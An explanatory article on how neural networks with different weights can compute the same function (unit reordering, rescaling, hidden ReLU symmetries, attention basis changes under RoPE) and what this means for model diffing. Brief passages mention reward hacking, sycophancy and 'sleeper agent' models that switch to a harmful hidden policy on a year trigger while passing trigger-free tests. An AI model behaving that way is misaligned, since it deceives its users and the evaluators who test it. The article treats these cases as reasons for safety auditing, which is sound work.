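# Weight symmetries and basis rotations: how neural networks can differ in their weights and compute the same function

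## Different weights, same function

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights. Training adjusts the weights step by step until the outputs fit the training data. Two networks with different weights can still compute the same function. In nearly every architecture in use, someone can rewrite the weights, sometimes beyond recognition, without changing the output on any possible input. Anyone who compares the insides of two networks has to account for such rewrites, because they look like changes in what the networks compute.

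An input passes through a network layer by layer. A typical layer multiplies the incoming vector (a list of numbers) by a matrix of weights and adds a constant, the bias, to each coordinate. Many layers then apply a simple nonlinear function to each coordinate separately, and each such coordinate is called a hidden unit. A common nonlinear function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The intermediate vectors are the network's activations, which change with the input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends.

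Today's large language models are mostly transformers. For each token (a word or part of a word), a transformer carries a vector called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. The layers contain attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP blocks, which contain the hidden units. No nonlinear function acts on the residual stream one coordinate at a time, so there is less reason to expect its individual coordinates to be meaningful than there is for hidden units. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) credits Elhage and colleagues with observing that one can rotate the whole stream and adjust the neighbouring weights to compensate, leaving the network's function unchanged. In real transformers, the normalization layers mean that this holds only under some conditions.

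Developers first pretrain a language model on an enormous body of text to produce a base model, then fine-tune it on a smaller, more targeted dataset, for instance to make it follow instructions. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, observe that many worrying behaviours arise during fine-tuning, including reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, and sycophancy, where it tells users what they want to hear. Simple evaluations may miss a hidden objective or a rare bad behaviour, so *Diff Mining* (2026) recommends examining the changes between two models over studying one model in isolation.

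Model diffing means comparing the insides of two models, usually a base model and its fine-tuned version, to find what changed. The phrase goes back to a forum post by evhub, *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), and Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues provided one of the main tools in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024). Anthropic compares model diffing to software review, where a programmer approving an update reads the 50 lines that a diff tool marks as changed instead of auditing a million lines of code. In neural networks, researchers look for differences in features (units of internal representation, often directions in activation space) and circuits (connected components that together carry out a computation). Barez and colleagues count a feature or circuit as a difference if only one model has it, or if both have it but use it differently.

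Comparing networks by their weights has the same difficulty as comparing programs by their text. If a programmer renames every variable in a large program, a diff tool will mark thousands of lines, although the program runs exactly as before.

### Two networks with two units each

A network small enough to check by hand can show the neural counterpart of renaming. It takes one number x as input and has two ReLU units. A unit with input weight w, bias b and output weight a contributes a · ReLU(wx + b), and the network's output is the sum of the two contributions. Each triple below gives (w, b, a) for one unit.

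| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Network A | (1, 0, 2) | (−1, 1, 3) |
| Network B | (−4, 4, 0.75) | (1, 0, 2) |

Written out, the two functions are

A(x) = 2 · ReLU(x) + 3 · ReLU(1 − x)

B(x) = 0.75 · ReLU(4 − 4x) + 2 · ReLU(x)

At x = 0.5, network A gives 2 · 0.5 + 3 · 0.5 = 2.5, and network B gives 0.75 · 2 + 2 · 0.5 = 2.5. At x = 2, the unit with the negative input weight outputs 0 in each network, so both networks give 2 · 2 = 4.

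Algebra shows that the two networks agree at every input, not just the two points already checked. For any positive number c, ReLU(cz) = c · ReLU(z). So 0.75 · ReLU(4 − 4x) equals 0.75 · 4 · ReLU(1 − x), which is 3 · ReLU(1 − x), the contribution of A's second unit. Network B is network A with the two units swapped and A's second unit rescaled, so that its input weight and bias are four times as large and its output weight is a quarter as large. Both networks compute 3 − 3x for negative x, 3 − x for x between 0 and 1, and 2x for x above 1.

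The distance between two networks' weights does not measure how much their functions differ. A naive slot-by-slot comparison of networks A and B gives the differences 5, −4, 1.25, −2, 1 and 1. Their squares sum to 48.5625, so the distance between the networks is the square root of that, about 6.97. The distance from A to the network whose weights are all zero is exactly 4. By this measure, A is closer to a network that always outputs zero than to B, which computes the same function as A.

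The two sets of weights can be arbitrarily far apart. If the factor were a million instead of 4, the function would still be the same. *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist, 2026) applies this kind of rescaling to whole layers of a two-layer ReLU network. It proves that rescaling can make several popular measures of a layer's quality, including standard matrix norms, larger or smaller than any chosen value without changing the function.

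Averaging the weights, a common way to merge models, also fails here. The average of A and B has the units (−1.5, 2, 1.375) and (0, 0.5, 2.5). It outputs about 2.97 at x = 0.5, where A and B both output 2.5, and 1.25 at x = 2, where both output 4. The second unit's input weight is −1 in A and 1 in B, so the weights average to 0 and the unit no longer responds to the input. The first unit is inactive past x = 4/3, so the output stays at 1.25 while the outputs of A and B keep increasing. Averaging two unaligned networks can thus destroy a function that they share. Swapping B's units back and undoing the rescaling before averaging gives A.

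Researchers measure this damage with the loss barrier, the largest excess loss on the straight line between two weight settings. For merging, *Training-Free Transformer Merging via Sequential Local Operator Alignment* (2026) recommends comparing models in functionally meaningful coordinates rather than relying on the raw weights alone.

Comparing activations instead of weights does not solve the problem. On the inputs 0.5 and 2, the hidden activations of network A are (0.5, 0.5) and (2, 0), and the cosine of the angle between them is about 0.71. In network B they are (2, 0.5) and (0, 2), with a cosine of about 0.24. Someone studying which inputs a network represents as similar would therefore describe A and B differently.

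In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) studied small ReLU networks that solve XOR (output 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1). For each network, they tabulated the inner products between the hidden activations for every pair of inputs, a standard summary of internal geometry. Networks with more units than the task needs could compute exactly the same function and have nearly uncorrelated tables, while some networks that computed different functions had highly correlated tables. Because these networks are tiny and have only one hidden layer, the result doesn't show how often this happens in language models.

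### Symmetries, orbits and empty differences

The swap and the rescaling are both parameter symmetries. A parameter symmetry is a transformation of a network's weights that leaves its function exactly the same. In the notation of Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, if θ stands for all the weights and g for the transformation, then

f(g · θ, x) = f(θ, x) for every θ and every input x.

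Every symmetry has an inverse, and applying two in a row gives another symmetry, so the symmetries of an architecture form a group in the mathematical sense. Many papers use the physics term "gauge" for this freedom to change the weights without changing the function.

The orbit of a weight setting is the set of all settings that parameter symmetries can reach from it. Swapping and rescaling network A's units can produce every network with units (c, 0, 2/c) and (−d, d, 3/d), in either order, where c and d are any positive numbers. These networks form two curved surfaces in a six-dimensional space, one for each order of the units. Network A is on one surface at c = d = 1, and network B is on the other at c = 1, d = 4. In *Same Function, Different Gradients*, Kim (2026) defines the orbit relative to a chosen family of transformations. This matters because a short list of known symmetries may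 not reach every weight setting that computes the function.

A functionally empty difference is a difference in weights or activation coordinates that does not change the output for any input. All the differences between A and B are functionally empty. Two models that someone wants to compare will usually have both empty differences and differences that change the function, which makes model diffing harder. For example, raising B's last weight from 2 to 2.1 changes the function (at x = 2 the output is now 4.2) but slightly reduces the raw distance to A, from about 6.97 to about 6.96. Undoing the swap and the rescaling reduces the distance to 0.1, all of which comes from the changed weight.

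*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) turns this into a rule for interpretability research. If a quantity computed from a model's internals changes when the weights change but the function doesn't, it is a property of the parameterization and not of the model.

Established methods can give different results for networks that compute the same function. Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, tested a statistical procedure that counts how many directions in a model's activations stand out from noise and uses the count to help judge whether a retrieved text contains the evidence for an answer. Karasan rotated the hidden coordinates of five language models and ran the procedure again. The matching change to the weights, which keeps the outputs the same, was made only on paper. The median flip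 rate for the procedure's yes-or-no verdicts was 0.26. Rerunning it with a new random seed and no rotation flipped none of 1,200 verdicts, so chance in the procedure does not explain the flips. Scores that are mathematically unaffected by rotations did not change, and they were about as good at separating texts that contain the evidence from texts that don't.

### Every input, or only the inputs tried

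A third network, with a single working unit (1, 2, 1), computes ReLU(x + 2). It gives 2.5 at x = 0.5 and 4 at x = 2, the same as A and B, so a test using only those two inputs would not distinguish the three networks. But at x = 1 the third network gives 3, while A and B give 2.

Zhao and colleagues distinguish functional symmetries, which preserve a network's output on all inputs, from data-dependent symmetries, which are guaranteed to preserve it only on a given batch of data. Mason-Williams and colleagues use "functionally preserving" more loosely. They also apply it to an experiment in which they reset single layers of a trained network to their starting values, or to new random ones, and find that for some layers the test accuracy hardly drops. This result is good evidence against a metric meant to predict accuracy, but it doesn't establish that the original and reset networks agree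 on inputs outside the test data.

The difference between agreeing on a test set and agreeing on every input matters for safety. Barez and colleagues describe "sleeper agent" models that behave normally when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and follow a harmful hidden policy when it gives 2024. Such a model could match a harmless one on every input in a test set that lacks the trigger. An algebraic identity like ReLU(cz) = c · ReLU(z) for c > 0 holds for all inputs, including those nobody has thought of. From here on, "the same function" means equality on every input.

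Computers round numbers, so two networks that compute the same function mathematically can still give slightly different outputs. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, relabelled the internal coordinates of seven transformers using valid symmetries, and the raw output scores changed by at most 0.000128. Two deliberately faulty relabellings changed them by about 10 and 106, which is far too much to mistake for rounding error.

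### How exposed a comparison is

How much of an observed difference is likely to be empty depends on how the two models are related.

A base model and its fine-tuned version start from the same weights. Unit 17 of the fine-tune began as unit 17 of the base, and ordinary fine-tuning isn't designed to reorder the units, so comparing the models unit by unit is a reasonable way to start. Sweeney's measurements support this as a default. The shared starting point doesn't guarantee that features still match, because the directions that represent them can rotate during fine-tuning. Barez and colleagues warn that current dictionary-based tools cannot distinguish a rotated feature from a new one.

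Two training runs from different random starts have no such common origin. The random initial weights help determine which unit learns which job, so unit 17 in one run corresponds no more closely to unit 17 in the other than to unit 203. *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026) calls any direct comparison of independently trained representations ill-defined until both networks are in a common coordinate system. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) gives rough figures for the contrast in Pythia-70m, a small open language model with a 512-dimensional residual stream. It measures how far a rotation is from no rotation. For runs from different seeds, the reference value is 32, the distance for a random rotation; between checkpoints of a single run, the distance was 16.81. A shared history therefore roughly halves the distance, over a stretch of training far longer than most fine-tuning. Independent runs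 also compute somewhat different functions, so no symmetry will make them match exactly. One can only look for the best match and then interpret the remaining difference.

When a model is deliberately re-expressed in different weights that compute the same function, none of the weight differences reflect a change in function. Such copies are common because compression software makes them as an intermediate step. Kim lists methods that even out the weight ranges of adjacent layers before rounding the weights to fewer bits, and others that rotate the internal representation before deleting rows and columns. In Sweeney's example, coordinate 17 of one checkpoint can be the negative of coordinate 203 of another while both compute the same function. Comparing raw weights is most misleading for these copies, but they are also excellent controls for testing diffing tools, because any changed mechanism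 a tool reports between a model and its copy is a false alarm.

A developer may both fine-tune a model and rotate it for compression, then release only the result. The release no longer shares the base model's coordinates, so an outsider can't compare the two as easily as an ordinary fine-tune and its base.

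## Reordering and rescaling hidden units

The swap and the rescaling that turn network A into network B work in a layer of any width. For an input vector x, a feed-forward layer computes

f(x) = W₂ φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂.

Row i of W₁ and entry i of b₁ hold the incoming weights and bias of hidden unit i, and column i of W₂ holds its outgoing weights. The nonlinear function φ acts on each coordinate separately. The MLP blocks of GPT-2, an early large language model from OpenAI, have this form.

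### Reordering

A permutation matrix P has a single 1 in each row and each column and zeros elsewhere, so multiplying a vector by P reorders its coordinates. Multiplying by the transpose Pᵀ restores the old order. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, write the reordering of hidden units as

W₁ → PW₁, b₁ → Pb₁, W₂ → W₂Pᵀ.

The new layer computes W₂Pᵀ φ(PW₁x + Pb₁) + b₂. The argument of φ is P(W₁x + b₁), the old vector with its entries reordered. Since φ applies the same function to every coordinate, reordering before or after φ gives the same result: φ(Pz) = Pφ(z). The output is therefore W₂PᵀPφ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, which equals f(x) because PᵀP = I.

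A general rotation fails at this step because rotating before ReLU gives a different result from rotating after it. Rotating the vector (1, −1) by 45 degrees gives about (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. Applying ReLU first gives (1, 0), which the rotation turns into about (0.71, 0.71). Since ReLU acts on each hidden unit separately, one may relabel the units' axes but not mix them.

A layer with n hidden units has n! orderings. Each MLP block in the smallest GPT-2 has 3,072 hidden units, and 3,072! is about 2.2 × 10^9381. The model has twelve such blocks, and the units in each can be reordered independently, so every GPT-2 of this size has around 10^112,576 copies that differ only in the order of their hidden units. Hidden units can also be reordered in networks other than language models. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026)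 covers reordering and rescaling in fully connected layers, convolutional layers and residual blocks.

### Rescaling and sign flips

Reordering needs only that all units in a layer share one nonlinear function. Rescaling depends on which function it is.

| Layer type | Property used | Change to one unit that preserves the function |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | ReLU(cz) = c · ReLU(z) for c > 0 | Incoming weights and bias times c, outgoing weights divided by c |
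| Squared ReLU | ReLU(cz)² = c² · ReLU(z)² for c > 0 | Incoming weights and bias times c, outgoing weights divided by c² |
| tanh | tanh(−z) = −tanh(z) | Reverse the sign of incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights |
| GELU | No such identity | None |
| SwiGLU | The output is proportional to the value branch | Value weights times s, outgoing weights divided by s, for any s ≠ 0 |

In matrix form, the ReLU change is W₁ → SW₁, b₁ → Sb₁, W₂ → W₂S⁻¹, where S is a diagonal matrix with positive diagonal entries. The derivation is the same as for permutations, with S in place of P. The entries must be positive because ReLU(−z) does not generally equal −ReLU(z). At z = 1, for example, the first is 0 and the second is −1. Zhao and colleagues treat ReLU and similar functions as homogeneous functions, for which multiplying the input by c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c.

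Unlike reordering, rescaling is continuous. Each ReLU unit has its own scaling factor, so the weights of a layer with 3,072 units can change in 3,072 independent directions without affecting the output. The only rescaling a tanh unit allows is a sign flip, so sign flips and reorderings together give a tanh layer with h units 2^h · h! equivalent settings, which are isolated from one another.

GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU used in GPT-2, is defined by GELU(z) = zΦ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Suppose that multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by c and its outgoing weights by k preserved its contribution. Then k · czΦ(cz) would equal zΦ(z) for every z. For large positive z, the right side is close to z. The left side would approach zero if c were negative, so c must be positive. Both Φ terms then approach 1, so kc = 1. The equation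 reduces to Φ(cz) = Φ(z), which forces c = 1 and rules out rescaling. For example, a GELU unit with z = 1 and outgoing weight 1 contributes 0.84. Doubling its incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weight raises this to 0.98. Theus and colleagues therefore allow only permutations for GELU layers.

Many recent language models use gated layers such as SwiGLU, where each hidden unit multiplies two numbers. A unit with gate weights g, value weights u and outgoing weights d contributes SiLU(g·x) · (u·x) · d, where SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e^(−z)) is another smooth variant of ReLU. This contribution is linear in u·x, so u can be multiplied by any nonzero factor, including a negative one, if d is divided by the same factor. Li and Shen (2026) use this rescaling in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*. The gate weights must stay unchanged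 when rescaling, and a reordering must move g, u and d together. A finding that fine-tuning doubled a unit's value weights is therefore hard to interpret without also checking its outgoing weights, which may have halved.

A ReLU unit can also be split in two, because ReLU(z) = ReLU(αz) + ReLU((1 − α)z) for any α between 0 and 1. With α = 1/3, network A's unit (−1, 1, 3) becomes the two units (−1/3, 1/3, 3) and (−2/3, 2/3, 3), which together still contribute 3 · ReLU(1 − x). Theus and colleagues use the term semi-permutations for both these splits and reorderings. GELU does not allow this split of the incoming weights, but with any nonlinearity one can replace a unit with two exact copies and divide its outgoing weight between them.

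### When the list is complete

Each operation so far preserves the function a network computes. A completeness theorem is the converse for a particular kind of network. If two such networks compute the same function, then these operations can turn one into the other. Given such a theorem, any difference in weights that remains after accounting for these operations means that the networks compute different functions.

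Hecht-Nielsen's 1990 work on permutations applies to layers whose units all share one nonlinear function. According to Zhao and colleagues, Hecht-Nielsen constructed a cone in weight space that holds a reordered copy of every possible network, and proved that a smallest search set exists in which no two points are reordered copies of each other. This removes the redundancy due to reordering, but other kinds may remain.

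Sussmann proved in 1992 that reorderings and sign flips generate every weight setting of the same size that computes the same function as a given irreducible tanh network with one hidden layer. In an irreducible network, every hidden unit has a nonzero outgoing weight and at least one nonzero incoming weight, and no two hidden units have the same incoming weights and bias, or exact negatives of each other's. *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net from Its Output* (Fefferman and Markel, 1993) extended the result to tanh networks with several layers under stricter conditions. Within a layer, the biases must be nonzero and differ in absolute value. All weights must be nonzero, and no ratio between two weights leaving the same unit may be a fraction with a denominator below a set bound. Weights drawn at random satisfy all these conditions with probability one.

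These theorems don't cover current language models. Zhao and colleagues list two extensions to other nonlinearities, one for functions whose second derivative is zero at the origin (Albertini and Sontag) and one for functions that level off at both ends (Kůrková and Kainen). GELU and SiLU, which these models use, meet neither condition.

### Spare units

The conditions matter because a reducible network has many more equivalent weight settings. If a unit's outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights can take any value. If its incoming weights are zero, its output is constant, and one can move that constant into the next layer's biases. If two units have identical incoming weights and biases, only the sum of their outgoing weights affects the function. This holds for any nonlinearity.

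With a single spare unit, hidden units can be reordered continuously without changing the function at any point. Suppose units P and Q contribute to the output and unit R has an outgoing weight of zero. We can gradually change R's incoming weights until they match P's, then gradually shift P's outgoing weight to R. P is now the spare, and the same two moves let it replace Q. Two more let Q replace R. After these six straight-line moves, P and Q have exchanged roles and R is spare again.

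Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, studies these paths for tanh networks with one hidden layer and proves that the equivalent settings of a reducible network form one connected set. Zhao and colleagues cite a related result by Şimşek and colleagues (2021) that adding one extra unit per layer to a minimal tanh network joins all its reordered copies into a single connected surface. The geometry of a network with spare units would therefore allow the units to move, so anyone who assumes that fine-tuning leaves each unit in its slot is relying on how training behaves.

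### Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks

ReLU creates further exceptions because it outputs exactly zero for all negative inputs. *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023) uses the term "hidden symmetry" for any change to the weights that preserves the function, other than reordering and positive rescaling, and describes four ways one can arise.

Dead units, which output zero on every possible input, are the simplest case. After the first layer, the inputs to a ReLU layer are all nonnegative, so a unit whose weights and bias are all negative is dead. Small changes to its incoming weights don't change what the network computes, and its outgoing weights can take any value. A unit that outputs zero on a whole test set may not be dead, because other inputs could activate it. GELU is zero only at zero, so a GELU unit is never exactly dead in this way.

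Individual weights can also be idle when both units they connect are active at times. Take a network with first-layer units u = ReLU(x) and v = ReLU(−x), and a second-layer unit

h = ReLU(v − wu − 1).

When x is positive, v is zero, so the second-layer unit is off for any w ≥ 0. When x is zero or negative, u is zero, so w has no effect. The network therefore computes ReLU(−x − 1) for every w ≥ 0. No unit is dead or duplicated, yet a weight-by-weight comparison could show an enormous change in w that affects no output.

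The other two mechanisms involve several units at once. A later ReLU may remove variation that earlier layers produced, so the weights that produced it no longer affect the network's output. Or the vectors reaching a layer may all lie in a lower-dimensional subspace, so changing a unit's weights in directions orthogonal to that subspace has no effect.

Several theorems establish that networks without hidden symmetries exist. Phuong and Lampert (2020) proved this for ReLU networks with at least two inputs, at least two units in each hidden layer, and layers that never get wider from input to output. They found an open region of weight space in which the function determines the weights, up to reordering and rescaling, among generic networks (those without special coincidences in their weights). Grigsby and colleagues covered networks in which no hidden layer is narrower than the input. Grillo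 and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, removed nearly all restrictions on shape. They proved that if the input and every hidden layer have width at least two, an open region exists where the function determines the weights among all networks of that architecture. But an open region can be a small part of weight space, and the same architectures can have other open regions with continuous hidden symmetries, even where no unit is removable.

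Grigsby and colleagues estimated the shares by drawing 5,000 random weight settings for each architecture and counting the independent ways in which small weight changes altered the function. The count can be at most the number of weights and biases minus the number of hidden units, because rescaling each hidden unit is one direction of change that leaves the function the same. For networks of depth 4, the share that reached this maximum was 25% when the input and hidden layers had width 5, 48% at width 10 and 66% at width 15. At depth 6, the shares were only 1%, 3% and 5%. These figures are lower bounds, because the method can undercount the directions but can't overcount them. They are a poor guide to trained models with thousands of units per layer, because the networks were tiny and untrained and the share rose as the input and hidden layers widened together. The results still show that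 hidden symmetries are not always rare exceptions.

### Two networks that no reordering or rescaling relates

*A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand. Networks C and D have two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and three hidden units. Each entry lists a unit's two incoming weights, its bias and its outgoing weight.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output bias |
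|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network C | (1, 1, −2, 1) | (−1, 0, −1, 1) | (0, −1, −1, 1) | −6 |
| Network D | (−1, −1, 2, 1) | (1, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 1, 1) | −10 |

At the input (3, 1), only unit 1 of network C is active, and the output is 2 − 6 = −4. In network D only units 2 and 3 are active, and the output is 4 + 2 − 10 = −4. The agreement holds everywhere because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z. Each unit of D is the corresponding unit of C with its incoming weights and bias reversed, so subtracting D from C gives

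(x₁ + x₂ − 2) + (−x₁ − 1) + (−x₂ − 1) − 6 + 10 = 0.

Positive rescaling never reverses the direction of a unit's incoming weights, and no unit in D has incoming weights that point in the same direction as those of any unit in C. The output biases also differ, and neither reordering nor rescaling changes them. Neither network has a dead or duplicate unit.

Ramakrishnan proves that for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, such reversals are the only symmetries beyond reordering, rescaling and the redundancies of spare units. Reversing a group of units adds a linear function of the input to the output, so it preserves the network's function only if the added terms cancel up to a constant, which the output bias can absorb. For weights drawn at random, exact cancellation has probability zero. Network C still satisfies the geometric conditions under which a lemma in the paper by Grigsby and colleagues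 excluded hidden symmetries, so those conditions can guarantee at most that no other solution lies nearby.

The example also works with other activation functions. Since Φ(z) + Φ(−z) = 1, GELU(z) − GELU(−z) is also exactly z, and the same holds for SiLU. If GELU replaces ReLU in both networks, they still agree on every input (at the origin both now output about −6.36). So two GELU networks can compute the same function without being reorderings of each other, even though GELU permits no rescaling of a single unit.

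With more layers, reversals no longer depend on coincidence. Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) point out in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* that a later unit with nonnegative weights and bias is always on, so it acts as a linear function. Adjusting such units can offset the reversal of others. They also construct networks in which each pair of consecutive layers determines its weights up to the standard symmetries but the whole network does not, so checking layer by layer cannot find every symmetry. Networks of different depths can also compute the same function. ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x)), which has two hidden layers, and ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), which has one, both clip x to the range from 0 to 1. Zhang and Bölcskei (2026) give this example in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*, where they translate ReLU networks into formulas of a many-valued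 logic. They prove that two non-degenerate networks agree for all inputs between 0 and 1 exactly when the axioms of that logic can turn one formula into the other.

A diff that removes only reorderings and rescalings would mark every hidden unit of C and D as changed, along with the output bias. An algorithm that pairs up similar units would not help, because the cosine between incoming weights (bias included) is negative for all nine pairings of a unit in C with a unit in D. If this kind of diff finds no remaining difference, the two networks compute the same function, but a remaining difference does not show that the function has changed.

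For a base model and its fine-tune, idle weights are probably a more realistic worry than reversals. On the straight line from C to D, every incoming weight and bias passes through zero at the midpoint, where the network outputs −8 for any input, and a short fine-tuning run seems unlikely to cross that point. An idle weight can drift in small steps without raising the loss. Anyone who suspects that a weight is idle can copy the base model's value back into the fine-tuned model and check whether any output changes, although this tests only the inputs they try. Gegenfurtner and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm that decides whether two networks compute the same function on all inputs, but it applies to generic three-layer ReLU networks with a bottleneck and not to transformers.

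## Changes of basis inside attention heads

Unlike hidden units, the coordinates inside an attention head don't each pass through a nonlinear function. This leaves much more freedom to change the weights without changing what the head computes, although how much depends on how the model encodes token positions.

A head computes three short vectors from each token's input vector x, which are a query W_Q x, a key W_K x and a value W_V x. Each of these matrices has D rows and E columns, where D is the width of the head and E is the width of the residual stream. In the smallest GPT-2, E is 768, D is 64 and each layer has 12 heads. The dot product of token m's query with token n's key gives a score for how much token m should draw on token n. The softmax function exponentiates token m's scores and divides the results by their sum, which gives positive attention weights that add up to one. The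 head averages the values using these weights, and the output matrix W_O maps the average back to width E. The layer adds up the results of all its heads.

### Matrices that cancel

The score of token m for token n is

(W_Q x_m)ᵀ(W_K x_n) = x_mᵀ W_QᵀW_K x_n.

Take any invertible D × D matrix S and change the weights to

W_Q → S W_Q, W_K → (S⁻¹)ᵀ W_K.

Replacing W_Q with SW_Q and W_K with (S⁻¹)ᵀW_K changes the product W_QᵀW_K to W_QᵀSᵀ(S⁻¹)ᵀW_K. Since Sᵀ(S⁻¹)ᵀ is the identity, the two products are equal, and every score stays the same. For example, the query (1, 1) and the key (3, 1) have a score of 4. If S doubles the first coordinate, the query becomes (2, 1) and the key becomes (1.5, 1), and their score is still 3 + 1 = 4.

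The value and output matrices have the same freedom. The attention weights are scalars, so the head's output is W_O W_V times a weighted average of the input vectors. For any invertible D × D matrix T, changing W_V to T W_V and W_O to W_O T⁻¹ leaves W_O W_V unchanged. S and T can be chosen independently of each other, and they can differ from head to head. The layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so reordering the heads also leaves the layer's output unchanged, as long as all four matrices of a head move together. Each layer of the smallest GPT-2 has 12 heads, which can be arranged in 12!, or about 479 million, orders.

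Without rotary position encoding, a head's weights affect its output only through the QK product W_QᵀW_K and the OV product W_O W_V. GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token vector before the first layer. As Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) note in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, adding fixed position vectors only shifts the inputs to attention, so the changes of basis that preserve these two products still leave the head's output unchanged.

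Comparing the four raw matrices separately can therefore show large changes when the head's function has not changed. Doubling W_Q and halving W_K changes every nonzero query and key weight but leaves every score the same. In *Multi-Head Self Attention Is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, Morrow (2026) counts the directions in weight space that leave the scores unchanged. A head has 2DE query and key weights, and S has D² free entries, so these directions make up D/(2E) of the total. For the smallest GPT-2, this is 1/24, or about 4%. Raw comparisons can still mislead, because moving along just one of these directions can alter all 98,304 query and key weights of a head.

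If a model has biases, the change of basis must apply to them too, so b_Q becomes S b_Q and b_K becomes (S⁻¹)ᵀb_K. Some biases are also redundant. The key bias adds the dot product of a token's query with b_K to all of that token's scores, and softmax ignores a constant added to every score. All 768 key biases in each layer of the smallest GPT-2 can therefore take any value without affecting the output. In small training runs, Morrow found that the gradient of the key bias was numerically zero, as expected. A value bias passes through the averaging unchanged because the attention weights sum to one, so the layer's output bias can absorb its contribution.

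Engineers already use the value-output freedom. In *Gauge Quant*, Bento and Seabra (2026) trained two language models, Qwen-2.5 0.5B and LLaMA-2 7B, on about 4 million further tokens while learning rotations that spread out unusually large activations. They then merged the attention rotations into W_V and W_O, and kept a separate rotation in the MLP blocks that is applied at run time. The rotated LLaMA-2 and a control with the same training but no rotation both had a perplexity of 4.08 (perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better). After the weights were rounded to 4 bits, the perplexity was 13.22 for the control and 5.45 for the rotated model. These figures come from a single stretch of 2,048 tokens, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The algebra guarantees the match before rounding, but rounding acts on each weight separately, so it can make two models that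 computed the same function behave differently.

The OV products of the rotated model and the original LLaMA-2 would differ only because of training, while their value matrices would also differ because of the rotation.

### Rotary position encoding

Many current language models use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates queries and keys by angles that depend on their tokens' positions. RoPE divides the D coordinates of a head into D/2 pairs, each of which spans a plane, so a head of width 128 has 64 planes. With the standard settings, the rotation is 1 radian per token in the first plane and about 0.0001 radians per token in the last.

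Let R_n be the matrix that performs all these rotations for position n. The score of token m for token n becomes

(R_m W_Q x_m)ᵀ(R_n W_K x_n) = x_mᵀ W_Qᵀ R_r W_K x_n, where r = n − m.

The two position rotations combine into a single rotation R_r between W_Q and W_K, which depends only on the offset r between the tokens. The change of basis turns R_r into SᵀR_r(S⁻¹)ᵀ. This equals R_r for every offset only if S commutes with all the rotations, meaning that applying S before or after any of them gives the same result.

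Few matrices do. The planes turn at different speeds, so S cannot mix coordinates from different planes. Within one plane, S must commute with a quarter turn. Writing out the products for a general 2 × 2 block shows that the two diagonal entries must be equal and the other two must be opposites:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | a | −b |
| Row 2 | b | a |

This block rotates the plane by some angle and scales it by √(a² + b²), which must be nonzero. A head of width 128 therefore has two free numbers in each of 64 planes, or 128 in total. Without RoPE, S has 128² = 16,384 free entries. Bento and Seabra, who considered only rotations, counted one angle per plane and judged these too few to help with compression.

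The earlier example shows how other matrices can change the score. Suppose the query (1, 1) and the key (3, 1) lie in one plane, and the offset between their tokens turns the key by 90 degrees. The key becomes (−1, 3) and the score is 2. The earlier stretch doubles the query's first coordinate and halves the key's, giving (2, 1) and (1.5, 1). The same 90-degree turn then takes the key to (−1, 1.5), and the score is −0.5. The stretch preserves the score at offset zero but not at this offset. Doubling the whole query, halving the whole key and turning both by the same angle would preserve both scores.

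The stretch also leaves the plain product W_QᵀW_K unchanged, so with RoPE, comparing this product is no longer enough to tell two heads apart. For instance, exchanging a head's fastest and slowest planes in both W_Q and W_K preserves the product but changes how every score depends on distance.

A family of matrices, one for each offset, takes the place of the plain product:

A_r = W_Qᵀ R_r W_K for r ≠ 0.

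At offset zero, the score is the dot product of a token's query with its own key, xᵀW_QᵀW_K x. This depends only on the symmetric part of W_QᵀW_K, so Tran and colleagues (2026) use that part as A₀.

One does not have to compare infinitely many matrices. Their proof writes each rotation as a sum over planes, which gives

A_r = Σᵢ [cos(rφᵢ) Cᵢ + sin(rφᵢ) Dᵢ],

where φᵢ is the angle by which plane i turns per token. Cᵢ is the product of the query and key rows for plane i, and Dᵢ is the same product with a quarter turn in between. Since all the φᵢ differ, the family fixes every Cᵢ and Dᵢ. For a head of width 128, comparing 64 pairs of matrices therefore covers every offset. The plain QK product is the sum of the Cᵢ, so it loses the information about which plane each part belongs to, as well as all the Dᵢ.

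RoPE doesn't rotate values, so it has no effect on the value-output side. It does make key biases affect attention, because a bias's contribution to a score now varies with the offset between query and key.

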